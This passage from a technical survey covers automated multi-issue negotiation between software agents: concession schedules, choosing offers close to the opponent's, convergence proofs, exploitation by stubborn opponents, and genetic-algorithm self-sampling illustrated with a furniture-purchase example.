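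### Computation as part of the strategy

An agent must find k good offers before it can send them, and time spent searching in one place is not available for another. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, analysed how two self-interested agents strategically choose where to spend their computation. In their example, two delivery companies each have to plan routes for their own vehicles, and could save mileage by pooling their deliveries. Each company's agent has a fixed number of computing steps before a deadline. It can spend each step on its own plan, on the other company's plan or on a joint plan, and every plan improves with more computation. The example limits the number of steps but does not otherwise penalise their use, whereas a phone that had to save its battery would also lose charge with each step.

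At the deadline, one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to share the value of the joint plan. If the other refuses, each company uses its own plan. In the simplest version, both agents know who will make the offer and how good each plan will be after any amount of computation.

The recipient should spend all its steps on its own plan, whatever the proposer does, because it never has to accept less than that plan is worth. Suppose that by the deadline the recipient's plan will be worth 40, and the proposer could complete either its own plan, worth 50, or a joint plan worth 100. The proposer should work only on the joint plan, offer the recipient 40 and keep 60. If the joint plan would reach only 85, the proposer would keep 45 after giving the recipient 40, so it should work on its own plan instead. Dividing its time would leave it with worse versions of both plans.

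Choosing what to compute is harder if the agents do not know which of them will make the offer. A strong individual plan protects the agent that receives the offer, but a strong joint plan is more useful to the agent that makes it. The best use of time also depends on what the other agent has computed, since an agent with a poor individual plan will accept a low offer. Larson and Sandholm prove that in some cases no fixed choice is stable, and the agents must randomise over what they compute.

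In *Bargaining with limited computation*, Larson and Sandholm (2001) call a solution a deliberation equilibrium when each agent's choice of what to compute is part of its strategy. When the agents cannot predict how fast their plans will improve, the proposer may want to spend some computing steps on the recipient's plan to estimate what the recipient would accept. It may also switch between plans several times as results come in. Finding an equilibrium can itself take a lot of computation, since the algorithm that finds the proposer's best policy takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

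In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, Larson and Sandholm let both agents compute one step in each round, after which one of them may propose a payment. The agents can also learn about each other's computation from these offers, because a rational agent does not offer a payment that would leave it worse off than acting alone on the plans it has found. The researchers show that, in equilibrium, the agents generally make no offers until the first deadline, so the game reduces to the single take-it-or-leave-it offer of the researchers' earlier model. The main exception is that the agents may agree earlier if all the plans stop improving before the deadline.

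This result does not carry over directly to the k-alternating protocol, where it would leave little reason to send several offers each round. In Larson and Sandholm's game, an offer is just a sum of money, and making one early mainly reveals how strong the proposer's position is. In the furniture case, offers also help the agents find a deal. If the seller stayed silent until the deadline, the buyer would have to choose its last three offers from all 56, with a 29 per cent chance of success instead of 85 per cent. Each agent could still prefer to let the other reveal more, and the protocol does not stop it from repeating its own favourite offers while it learns from its opponent's.

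The equilibrium calculations also rely on information that agents at the trade fair lack. Larson and Sandholm assume that each agent knows how the other's plans are likely to improve with computation, and can work on the other's problem itself. A visitor's agent cannot evaluate offers with the vendor's utility function. It is more like the agents in Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, which do not know their own preferences at the start and have to work them out. It must decide which offers to evaluate. It can look for the offers it likes best, which helps it make strong demands, or for acceptable offers close to what the vendor has proposed, which makes a deal more likely. The right balance depends on how the vendor's agent bargains, which the visitor's agent can only learn during the negotiation.

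## Conceding and choosing the offer closest to the opponent's

In every round of the k-alternating protocol, an agent must decide how much utility to ask for and which offers at that level to send. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues use a schedule based on the time left to set a target utility, then a rule based on distance to pick offers that meet it.

### Concession schedules and the acceptance test

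Their target for round t is

U(t) = 1 − (1 − RU)(t/T) ± δ,

where RU is the agent's reservation utility, T is its deadline and δ is a small margin. The target starts at 1, falls by the same amount every round and reaches the reservation utility at the deadline. The margin is there because an exact target may match no offer at all. In the furniture case, no offer is worth exactly 0.90 to the buyer. With δ = 0.05, the buyer can use anything worth between 0.85 and 0.95, which includes the offers worth 0.94.

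This schedule is linear. Raising t/T to a power β makes the agent concede late if β is above 1 (called "boulware") or early if β is below 1 (called "conceder"). The table shows the targets for T = 10 and a reservation utility of 0.2, without the margin.

| t | Late (β = 5) | Linear (β = 1) | Early (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
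| 8 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, so their utilities add up to 1 and they can agree once their targets total 1 or less. Two linear agents can first agree at t = 7, when each asks for 0.44. A late conceder and a linear agent can first agree at t = 9, when the late conceder asks for 0.53 and the linear agent asks for 0.28. Conceding late therefore helps against an opponent that concedes steadily, but two late conceders cannot agree until the deadline.

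With several issues, conceding late also leaves little time to look for a deal. Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, point out that when two agents bargain over price alone, an offer at one side's limit will be acceptable to the other if any deal is possible. With several issues, an agent can concede to its reservation utility and still propose something the other side cannot accept. If the furniture buyer's limit were 0.81 and the seller's 0.60, the seller would reject 50 of the 56 offers at the buyer's limit.

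Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues use the linear schedule because they assume the agents have similar market power and deadlines. In their experiments, the deadline is ten rounds and the reservation utility is zero, so the target falls by 0.1 per round.

An agent accepts the best offer it has received if that offer is worth at least U(t + 1), the target for the batch it would otherwise send next. Refusing would make little sense, since its next offers would be worth the same or less to it. In the researchers' run of the furniture case, the buyer proposes (1, 1, 1) in round 3. The offer is worth 0.69 to the seller, who refuses because it is about to ask for 0.75 to 0.85. In the next round, the seller's range falls to 0.65 to 0.75, and it proposes (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), both worth 0.81 to the buyer. The buyer accepts (1, 2, 1) because its own last offer was worth only 0.69 to it.

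### From trade-offs to the closest offer

A target of 0.81 leaves the buyer with 56 offers to choose from. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, proposed choosing the one most similar to the opponent's last offer. If the agent's previous offer was worth θ to it and the opponent replied with y, the agent sends

the offer z that maximises Sim(z, y), among all z with V(z) = θ,

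where V is the agent's own utility function and Sim measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent loses nothing by this, because every candidate has the same value to it. The opponent may gain, because its own proposal must have been acceptable to it and a similar package may be too. A seller who asked for £20 will probably prefer £18 to £10.

To find such an offer, Faratin and colleagues start from the opponent's offer and climb towards θ in a fixed number of steps. At each step, the algorithm randomly generates several packages that are all better for the agent by the same amount, and keeps the one most similar to the opponent's offer. In their example, a car dealer has proposed a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer has asked for a yellow one for £21,000 immediately. The algorithm generates three packages, each worth about 0.56 to the dealer:

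| Package | Similarity to the customer's offer |
|---|---|
| Yellow, £28,132, 5 weeks | 0.839 |
| Red, £26,568, 12 weeks | 0.828 |
| Violet, £28,506, 7 weeks | 0.751 |

The dealer offers the yellow car. The price is higher, but the customer gets the requested colour and waits half as long. Whether the customer prefers this to the original proposal depends on how much the customer values colour and speed, which the dealer does not know.

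Faratin and colleagues tested the algorithm on four issues with two agents whose priorities were nearly opposite. When it generated only five packages per step, or took only one step, the opponent gained little and sometimes lost. The opponent did better with 100 packages per step and 40 steps, and increasing the number of packages to 200 made no noticeable difference. The algorithm can weight issues by how much they seem to matter to the opponent. Knowing the order of the opponent's priorities worked about as well as knowing the exact weights. Random weights did worse than equal ones.

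They also compared whole negotiations. Two agents that kept their utility constant until the exchange stalled, then conceded 0.05, achieved the highest total utility but took 19 rounds. Two agents that alternated between trade-offs and ordinary concessions agreed after 13 rounds, with a total of 1.18. These figures come from single cases. The climbing algorithm works only for additive utility functions, though the researchers note that the rule itself does not need additivity.

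Sycara, Lai and Li (2006), in *A Decentralized Model for Multi-attribute Negotiations*, combined the rule with making k offers per turn, and Lai and colleagues developed the same strategy in 2008. The agent identifies the offer in the opponent's last batch that has the highest utility for itself, then finds the closest offer to it on its own current iso-utility set. This offer is the seed, and the agent draws the other k − 1 offers at random from a neighbourhood of it.

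In the earlier exchange in the furniture case, (6, 1, 1) is the best of the seller's three opening offers for the buyer. Of the 56 offers, the closest to it is (1, 1, 1), which changes only the price. This offer is worth 0.69 to the seller, the highest value among the 56. The rule lets the buyer find it without knowing anything about the seller's fourteen constraints.

Lai and colleagues report that their agents reached nearly Pareto-optimal agreements even with complex preferences and no information about the opponent. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues later implemented the strategy with access to every offer and ran it on random utility functions with six issues. As k, the number of offers per turn, rose from 1 to 7, the deals moved closer to both the Pareto frontier and the Nash point. Lai and colleagues had also found that more offers per turn help.

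### A worked exchange on two issues

The rule is easiest to follow on two continuous issues, x and y, each between 0 and 1. Let the agents have the utility functions

u_A = 1 − 0.8x² − 0.2y²

u_B = 1 − 0.2(1 − x)² − 0.8(1 − y)².

Agent A wants both issues, x and y, at 0 and cares mostly about x. Agent B wants both at 1 and cares mostly about y. Each sends one offer per turn, and their targets fall from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8.

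Both open with their favourite offers, (0, 0) and (1, 1). For its next offer, A needs the point closest to (1, 1) among those worth 0.9 to it, so it minimises (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² subject to 0.8x² + 0.2y² = 0.1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the solution has the form

x = 1/(1 + 0.8λ), y = 1/(1 + 0.2λ),

and the constraint gives λ ≈ 4.24. A therefore offers (0.23, 0.54). B refuses, because this is worth 0.71 to it and its next target is 0.9, and the exchange continues in the same way.

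| Sender | Target | Offer (x, y) | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.0 | (1, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.9 | (0.23, 0.54) | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.9 | (0.42, 0.80) | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.8 | (0.33, 0.75) | 0.80 | 0.86 |

B accepts A's third offer because its next target is 0.8. The most B could get from any offer worth 0.80 to A is 0.87, so the deal is almost efficient. It is also close to the Nash point, (0.2, 0.8), where each agent gets 0.84. If the agents had conceded equally on both issues, they would have met at (0.5, 0.5) with 0.75 each.

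A concedes mainly on y because y matters less to it, and y happens to matter more to B. When the agents have similar priorities, the rule starts from an offer that is worse for B. If B had the same weights as A, the offer (0.23, 0.54) would be worth only 0.48 to B, while (0.32, 0.32), which has the same value to A, would be worth 0.53 to B. Faratin and colleagues' tests used nearly opposite priorities, so they also show the rule under favourable conditions.

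### When agreement is guaranteed

Lai and Sycara (2009), in *A Generic Framework for Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation*, described a two-agent version of this method. Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Bilateral Multiple-issue Negotiation with No Information about the Opponent*, proved that it leads to agreement, and Zheng and colleagues extended the proof to any number of agents. The two-agent result has these conditions:

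- Every issue is continuous.
- Both utility functions are strictly concave, so a mixture of two different offers is always worth more than the same mixture of their utilities.
- The agreement zone, meaning the offers that both agents would accept at their reservation utilities, has an interior and is not just a point or a line.
- Both agents keep conceding until they reach their reservation utilities.

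If each agent always replies with the offer on its current iso-utility set that is closest to the opponent's, their offers converge to an agreement. The speed of concession does not affect convergence, and the agents can concede on different schedules. The later journal article, *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information*, also gives a convergence result that does not depend on the concession strategy.

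The proof rests on a property of convex sets, which are sets that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. When a utility function is concave, the offers worth at least a given target form a convex set. Suppose B has offered b, and a is the closest offer in A's set. For any offer z in A's set,

|a − z|² ≤ |b − z|² − |a − b|².

So moving from b to a brings the offer closer to every package that A would accept. Any package z inside the agreement zone is worth more to each agent than its reservation utility, so the agents' targets eventually fall low enough for both to accept z. From then on, each reply reduces the squared distance to z by at least the square of the gap between the two offers. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the gaps must shrink towards zero and the offers meet.

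The last step of the worked exchange illustrates the inequality. Let z be the Nash point, which both agents would accept at a target of 0.8. B's offer is at a squared distance of 0.047 from z, and A's reply is at a squared distance of 0.010 from B's offer. By the inequality, the squared distance from A's reply to z must be at most 0.037, and it is 0.019.

The inequality also gives only a weak guarantee when time is short. On two issues, the squared distance to z can be as large as 2, so the proof guarantees a gap below 0.001, the tolerance in Zheng and colleagues' simulations, only after two million replies. Their simulated pairs needed 72 rounds on average over 100 random cases, which would still be too many for an agent with a ten-round deadline. The product of the two utilities averaged 93 per cent of the product at the Nash point. Zheng and colleagues also show that if both agents reach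 their reservation utilities in finite time, they come within any chosen tolerance of agreement in finite time, but not necessarily before a given deadline.

The theorem guarantees that the agents reach an agreement, but not that it is efficient. The deals still tend to be good, probably for a geometric reason. If the agents concede slowly, their offers settle near the two closest points of their acceptable sets. These sets first touch at a single point, and no other offer is at least as good for both agents. If the agents concede faster, the sets overlap more before the agents notice, so the deal can be less efficient.

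### Stubborn and misleading opponents

The rule lets an opponent influence the agent's next offer. In the worked exchange, B could have sent (0.45, 1) in its second turn instead of (0.42, 0.80). A would have refused it and replied with (0.26, 0.85), worth 0.87 to B instead of 0.86. The reply would still have been worth 0.80 to A, because A's schedule fixes that utility and B's offer only determines where A searches on the iso-utility set. To work out the best offer to send for this purpose, B would need to know A's utility function.

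Repeating a favourite offer is easier and more damaging. Suppose B sends (1, 1) every time while A concedes linearly from 1 towards a reservation utility of zero. When A's target reaches 0.5, A offers (0.66, 0.88), which is worth 0.97 to B. B risks reaching A's deadline, but it doesn't need to know A's preferences. A can't respond to B's repetition if its concession schedule depends only on time.

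Zheng and colleagues therefore propose reactive concession. Agent A uses its own utility function to compare the last two offers from its opponent, B, and lowers its target by the difference. If B stops conceding, all its later offers lie on one of B's iso-utility sets. A can still gain as B moves within that set, but only up to the offer there that is best for A. After that, A stops conceding too, and the negotiation may stall even though a deal is possible. In one of their simulations, with five agents and three issues, one agent stopped conceding partway, the others soon stopped as well, and they reached no agreement.

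Zheng and colleagues conclude from this threat that a rational agent has no reason to stop conceding, because it cannot tell whether the other agent's remaining concessions would be enough for a deal, and a deal is worth more than none. The argument shows that stopping is risky, but not that it always leaves the agent worse off. An agent that thinks a deal is close might reasonably risk stopping.

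Reactive concession can also go too far. When B moves its offer from (1, 1) to (0.42, 0.80), it gives up 0.10 of its own utility, but A's utility for B's offer rises by 0.73. If A matched this gain in full, it would lower its target by 0.73. In a short conference paper with the same title as the full report, Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2013) let the agent concede in proportion to the perceived gain, which would allow a smaller concession.

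The formula in the full report uses the absolute difference between the opponent's last two offers, so it counts a worse offer as a concession. A dishonest opponent could exploit this. The offers (0.42, 0.80) and (1, 0.65) are both worth 0.90 to B, but they are worth 0.73 and 0.12 to A. B could alternate between them without conceding anything, and A would lower its target by about 0.62 each time until the target reached A's limit. Counting only improvements on the opponent's best offer so far would prevent this.

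### Gaps in the iso-utility set

The convergence theorem does not cover whole-number issues or utility functions with several peaks. For example, agents A and B might negotiate over a single issue, a delivery slot numbered from 0 to 9. A values slots 0 and 9 at 1 and the others at 0. B values slots 4 and 9 at 1 and the others at 0, so slot 9 is ideal for both.

If A opens with slot 0, B replies with slot 4, which is closer to 0 than slot 9 is. Slot 4 is four steps from slot 0 and five from slot 9, so A proposes slot 0 again. The agents repeat these two offers until the deadline. Lowering their targets does not help, because neither agent has any offers of intermediate value. A's reply moves the offer from five steps away from the agreement at slot 9 to nine steps away, which cannot happen when the acceptable set is convex.

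Sending two offers per turn solves the problem if A sends its two closest acceptable slots, 0 and 9. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues choose offers this way, taking those on the iso-utility set that are closest to any offer in the opponent's last batch. Lai and colleagues' method could still fail here because it draws the extra offers from around the seed, and a small neighbourhood of slot 0 does not include slot 9.

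Weighted constraints often produce such gaps. At a utility of 0.94, the furniture buyer's iso-utility set has at least two separate parts, one containing (1, 7, 3) and another containing (1, 1, 5). If the seller's offers are near one part, the buyer may never propose anything from the other. Lai and colleagues say their model suits complex utility functions in continuous domains. Continuity alone does not restore the guarantee, because a continuous function with two peaks can also have a disconnected iso-utility set.

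### What distance says about the opponent's preferences

Even when the agents converge, the rule is useful only if the opponent values nearby offers similarly. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues measure closeness by Euclidean distance, with each issue scaled from 0 to 1. This is reasonable for price, where the order of the levels matters to both sides, but not for chair models, whose numbers are only labels.

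Suppose the seller has offered (7, 9, 1) and the buyer wants an offer worth 0.81. The closest such offer to the seller's is (1, 6, 1), because chair 6 has the nearest number to chair 9 among the chairs that give the buyer this utility. But the seller scores chair 9 at 25 points and chair 6 at 5, its lowest score for any chair. The offer is worth 0.59 to the seller, compared with 0.69 for (1, 1, 1), which is farther away. Renumbering the chairs would change the buyer's choice, even though both parties' preferences would stay the same.

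Faratin and colleagues' method avoids this by comparing values on meaningful criteria. For colours, it averages the similarities in warmth, luminosity and visibility, weighted 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Yellow then has a similarity of 0.83 to red and 0.27 to violet. A furniture designer could compare chairs by material, style and height in the same way. This takes more work, and it helps only if the criteria reflect what the opponent cares about. Without such knowledge, an agent could count how many issues differ between two offers. This is less informative, because all other chairs would be equally far from chair 9, but it does not favour chair 6.

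When issues are interdependent, an offer's distance from the opponent's offer is a less reliable guide to its value for the opponent, even if the issues have a natural order. The buyer's offer (1, 1, 6) is worth 1.00 to the buyer. Changing the table by one number to (1, 1, 7) reduces this to 0.69, but changing it by five to (1, 1, 1) reduces it only to 0.81. A seller that chose the closer of these two offers would choose (1, 1, 7), which is worse for the buyer.

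Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2011), in *A Region-Based Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol for Non-Monotonic Utility Spaces*, tested a form of the rule on functions with many peaks. They adapted a protocol that Lai and Sycara had designed and analysed with monotonic functions, where an agent always wants more, or always less, of each issue. For the harder tests, they built functions by adding up randomly placed bell-shaped peaks. They varied the functions' ruggedness, measured by correlation length, which is the distance at which the correlation between the utilities of two offers falls below 0.5. If the closest offer on the agent's iso-utility set is farther than this from the opponent's last offer, the last offer provides little evidence of how much the opponent would value the closest one. The paper calls similarity a weak criterion in such spaces, and a protocol in which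 agents exchange whole regions did better.

Their result is compatible with the good performance that Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues found with full access to all offers, because the two teams used different utility functions. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues used constraints that cover ranges of neighbouring values, so a slightly changed offer often still satisfies most of the same constraints. How well the rule works for an agent therefore depends on how smooth the opponent's preferences are, and it cannot measure this from its own utility function.

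### The cost of finding the closest offer

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues' main objection to Lai and colleagues' strategy is that an agent may have to explore its whole utility function to be sure of finding the closest offer at a given utility. Some utility functions do not require this. For concave functions on continuous issues, standard optimisation methods find the closest point directly. For additive functions, Faratin and colleagues' algorithm runs in average time proportional to the number of issues, although it does not guarantee the most similar offer.

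An agent with interdependent issues could also search outwards from the opponent's offer instead of first listing its iso-utility set. With ten ten-valued issues, 91,215 offers differ from a given offer in one, two or three issues. The trade-fair phone, at its estimated speed, could check them in about two seconds. But early in a negotiation, the opponent's offer is usually far below the agent's target utility, and changing three issues may not be enough to reach it. Allowing up to five changes raises the number of offers to about 16 million, and the phone would need more than five minutes to check them for each offer received. The agent can avoid this delay by choosing the closest offer from a small sample of offers it has evaluated, but its choice can then be no better than the offers in the sample.

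## Sampling one's own utility function before the negotiation

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues replace the full list of offers with a short one, which the agent prepares before the negotiation in a step they call self-sampling. The agent searches its own utility function, keeps a fixed number of offers with their utilities, and treats this list as an approximation of the whole function. A visitor's phone at the trade fair can use the same list with every vendor, as long as its owner's preferences stay the same.

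### What the sample should contain

The agent starts with high demands, so it needs offers that are worth a lot to it. These offers should also differ from one another, because the agent does not yet know which kinds the opponent likes. When it concedes later, it will also need offers at lower utility levels.

A short list cannot do all of this well. The furniture buyer has 34 offers worth at least 150 of its 160 points, but all of them have price level 0 or 1, and none is worth more than 0.41 to the seller. A buyer that stored only these would have no acceptable offer to propose to a seller who insists on 0.60. A list spread evenly over the outcome space would include too many offers of low value to the buyer, since the average offer is worth only 0.40 to it.

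Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues look for offers that have good utility and differ significantly from one another, because such offers may point to different regions where a deal is possible. Their search does not separately target lower utility levels.

### Random draws

The simplest way to build the list is to pick offers at random. If the buyer draws 16 different offers from its 1,000, the chance of missing all 34 of the best is

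(966/1000) × (965/999) × … × (951/985) ≈ 0.57.

A random sample of 16 offers misses all eight offers worth 1.00 about 88 per cent of the time. It finds lower-utility offers more often because most offers are at those levels. On average, 5.6 of the 16 are worth at least 0.50.

The agent can also draw many more offers than it intends to store and keep only the best. This works in small spaces but becomes impractical as the number of issues grows. Suppose a constraint allows only four of the ten values for each issue. With ten issues, an average of 1.4 out of 13,000 random draws satisfy it, and with fifteen, the chance that even one does is about 1 in 70. A search that builds on the good offers it has already found can do better if the utilities of offers around a peak indicate that the peak is nearby.

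### Why an ordinary genetic algorithm settles on one peak

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. Here it maintains a population of candidate offers and uses each offer's utility as its fitness. Crossover makes new offers by combining the issue values of two parents, and mutation changes some values at random. Selection then favours the fitter offers, and the cycle repeats for many generations.

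The method is good at finding one high peak, but the whole population tends to end up on it. Suppose half of the buyer's population sits on a peak worth 160 points and half on one worth 150, and each offer is copied in proportion to its utility. If we ignore crossover and mutation, the ratio between the two groups grows by a factor of 160/150 each generation. After 100 generations it is about 635 to 1, so the lower peak's share of a population of 16 or even 128 is less than one offer.

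A population can lose a peak even when the peaks are equally high, because the number of copies on each one also fluctuates by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Once a peak has lost all its copies, selection cannot restore them. In a population of 16 that starts evenly divided between two equal peaks, one peak loses all its copies after about 22 generations on average.

Niching methods keep a population of offers spread over several peaks of the utility function. One of them, fitness sharing, divides fitness among offers that are close together, so a crowded peak becomes less attractive. The designer must then choose the distance at which offers count as close. In another family of methods, called crowding, a new offer competes for its place in the population only with a similar offer. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues chose crowding partly because it needs no parameters beyond those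 of an ordinary genetic algorithm.

In De Jong's original version, each new offer replaces the most similar member of a random part of the population. If that part contains nothing similar, the new offer replaces one from a different peak. *Genetic Algorithms for multimodal optimization* (2015), a review, notes that this version often failed to prevent drift. Mahfoud later restricted the competition to parents and their own offspring. In Covantes Osuna and Sudholt's description, the algorithm divides the population into pairs, and each child competes with the parent it resembles more. This also saves computation, because the algorithm no longer compares each child with many other members.

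### The self-sampling algorithm

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues use Mahfoud's scheme with two selection rules. In each generation, the agent shuffles its population, takes the offers two at a time, and does the following with each couple:

1. With a probability of 80 per cent, it crosses the two parents to make two children. Otherwise it mutates each parent to make one child.
2. It matches each parent with one child, choosing the matching with the smaller total Euclidean distance.
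3. With a probability of 80 per cent, it decides both parent–child contests by deterministic crowding. Otherwise it decides both by probabilistic crowding.
4. The two winners go into the next generation.

The furniture case shows how this matching preserves different kinds of offers. Suppose the parents are (1, 5, 0), worth 0.81 to the buyer, and (0, 1, 5), worth 0.94. Crossover swaps their prices, producing the children (0, 5, 0) and (1, 1, 5), again worth 0.81 and 0.94. If the agent kept the best two of the four, it would keep (0, 1, 5) and (1, 1, 5), which differ only in price, and lose the combination of chair 5 and table 0. With crowding, (1, 5, 0) competes with (0, 5, 0), and (0, 1, 5) competes with (1, 1, 5), so one offer of each kind survives whichever wins. This matters for the negotiation because (1, 5, 0) is worth 0.49 to the seller, while neither offer with table 5 is worth more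 than 0.26 to the seller.

Deterministic crowding always selects the offer with the higher utility, and picks either one if they are equal. Under probabilistic crowding, the first of two offers with utilities f₁ and f₂ wins with probability

p₁ = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂).

In a contest between utilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the better offer therefore wins with probability 0.9/1.5, or 60 per cent.

| Rule | Offer worth 0.9 wins | Offer worth 0.6 wins |
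|---|---|---|
| Deterministic crowding | 100% | 0% |
| Probabilistic crowding | 60% | 40% |
| The 80/20 mixture | 92% | 8% |

The published formula for probabilistic crowding contains an error. In this contest, it selects the better offer if a random number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.6, and the worse one if the number is above 0.4, so a draw of 0.5 would select both. The second threshold should also be 0.6. Sánchez Anguix's MSc thesis on the same method, *Genetic-Aided Multi-Issue Bilateral Bargaining Model for Complex Utility Functions*, has the formula in the same form.

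According to *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009), deterministic crowding guarantees that every member of the population, or a direct descendant of it, survives into the next generation. However, the descendant may be on a different peak of the utility function. If the agent mutates (1, 5, 3), worth 0.81, into (1, 7, 3), worth 0.94 and on another peak, the new offer replaces the old one. Over many generations, offers of middling utility tend to disappear in this way.

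Probabilistic crowding gives weaker offers, and the regions they come from, a chance to survive, but it can also discard the best offer the agent has found. A parent worth 1.00 loses almost half of its probabilistic contests against a child worth 0.94. Under the mixture, it loses about 10 per cent of all such contests, so its chance of surviving ten in a row is only 36 per cent. The algorithm keeps no separate record of the best offer so far, although adding one would be easy.

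*A comparison of different types of Niching Genetic Algorithms for variable selection* (2020) describes deterministic crowding as faster and more stable from run to run than probabilistic crowding, which needs a random number for every contest. This speed difference is unlikely to matter when evaluating an offer takes much longer than drawing a number. Self-sampling is also not repeatable under the deterministic rule, because the pairing, crossover and mutation are still random, so two runs for the same buyer can store different offers.

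### Evaluations and stored offers

In most of their experiments, Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues stored 128 offers and ran the search for 100 generations. A population of 128 forms 64 couples with two children each. The agent already has the parents' utilities, so each generation requires 128 new evaluations, or 12,800 over 100 generations. Read literally, the published algorithm runs one more generation because it checks the counter only at the end of each pass. With that generation and the initial population included, the total is 13,056.

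The agent thus evaluates about a hundred offers for every one it stores. Some of these are repeats, since crossing two similar parents often reproduces them, and an agent that remembered earlier results could skip those. The researchers' figures for "sampled" offers include the 128 stored offers and the ones generated during the negotiation, but not the thousands that the agent evaluated and discarded beforehand. The figures are therefore a fair measure of storage but understate the computation.

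How much this matters depends on the size of the space.

| Ten-valued issues | Offers | Evaluations in self-sampling, as a share of all offers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^4 | 131% |
| 5 | 10^5 | 13% |
| 6 | 10^6 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 10^7 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.00013% |

With four issues, the smallest case in the experiments, an agent would need fewer evaluations to check every offer than to run the genetic algorithm. Self-sampling then saves memory but no time. With six or more issues, it saves a lot of computation.

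The search is manageable when evaluations are quick, as on the trade-fair phone. For the haulage firm, which needs a second of route planning for each evaluation, the same search would take 3.6 hours. The firm would have to use a much smaller population or fewer generations, and the experiments did not test how well the method works with so few evaluations. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the population, so the largest population in the experiments, 4,096 offers, implies more than 400,000 evaluations.

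The furniture example is too small to show that the search reduces the number of evaluations. With a population of 16, the search makes about 1,600 evaluations in a space of 1,000 offers. An agent that drew 1,600 offers at random, with repeats, would find 27 of the 34 best on average, and could fill its list from those. The comparison with 16 random draws therefore shows why an agent needs to search before it stores anything, but not that a genetic algorithm is the best way to search. In larger spaces, other methods are also candidates, such as simulated annealing from random starting points, which Ito and colleagues use.

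### The sixteen offers stored for the furniture buyer

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues list the 16 offers that one run of the algorithm stored for the buyer. The last two columns below, calculated from the seller's point list, compare the stored offer that is best for the seller with the seller's best possible offer at the same level.

| Buyer's utility | Stored offers (price, chair, table) | Seller's best among these | Seller's best at this level |
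|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | (0, 1, 6), (1, 1, 6) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.94 | (0, 1, 5), (1, 2, 5), (0, 7, 3), (1, 7, 3), (1, 7, 4), (1, 8, 3), (1, 8, 4), (1, 9, 2), (1, 9, 3) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.81 | (1, 3, 0), (1, 5, 0), (1, 5, 3) | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.63 | (0, 2, 4), (1, 9, 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The search did well at finding high-utility offers. Eleven of the 16 are worth at least 0.94, and they come from both of the buyer's main peaks (chairs 0 to 3 with tables 5 and 6, and chairs 7 to 9 with tables 2 to 4). An ordinary genetic algorithm would probably have lost one of these peaks. The variety is still modest, because seven of the eleven lie on the second peak and many of them differ by a single step in one issue. All 16 offers have price level 0 or 1.

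The sample contains few bids at the utility levels to which the buyer will later concede. The next table uses the researchers' ten-round concession schedule with a margin of 0.05.

| Round | Target range | Stored offers in range | All offers in range | Average number in 16 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95–1.00 | 2 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.85–0.95 | 9 | 26 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75–0.85 | 3 | 82 | 1.3 |
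| 4 | 0.65–0.75 | 0 | 70 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.55–0.65 | 2 | 91 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.45–0.55 | 0 | 135 | 2.2 |

The 26 offers worth exactly 0.75 count for both round 3 and round 4. The buyer has no stored offer for round 4 and none from round 6 onwards. In those rounds it could repeat an offer that is better for itself, but then it would not be conceding.

The two offers worth 0.63 may well have survived by luck. Each is one table model away from an offer worth 0.94, so a single deterministic contest against that neighbour would have removed it. They probably won a probabilistic contest late in the search or were never compared with a better child. Other niching methods may keep such offers more reliably, but only when they are lower peaks. *A Cumulative Multi-Niching Genetic Algorithm for Multimodal Function Optimization* (2013) notes that several crowding methods still favour the higher peaks, and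 that restricted competition selection is better at keeping weak ones. Many of the offers an agent needs for a concession are on the slopes, where no niching method is designed to keep them.

The agent could instead stop discarding the offers it evaluates, which would require no extra evaluations. *A Cumulative Multi-Niching Genetic Algorithm* also notes that none of the niching algorithms it reviews records everything it evaluates, and proposes one that does. For six issues, at four bytes per number, all 13,056 offers from a self-sampling run and their utilities would take about 370 kB, less than a thousandth of the trade-fair phone's memory. The record would include the random initial population and thousands of rejected children, many of them at the middle levels where the final population has gaps.

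The most damaging gap in the buyer's list is at a utility of 0.81, where it has stored only three of the 56 offers. The best of the three gives the seller 0.49, so a seller who insists on 0.60 would reject them all. The first stored offer that this seller would accept is (1, 9, 1), which gives the seller 0.69 and the buyer 0.63. The Nash point would also give the seller 0.69 but would give the buyer 0.81, so with this list the buyer would lose almost a fifth of its maximum utility without any gain to the seller.

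The buyer's own utility function contains no information about the seller's preference for table 1, so this is not a failure of the search. The buyer can learn of that preference only once bargaining starts. In the researchers' run, the seller opened with (8, 1, 1) and (9, 1, 1), and every later offer also included table 1.

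## Sampling new offers during the negotiation

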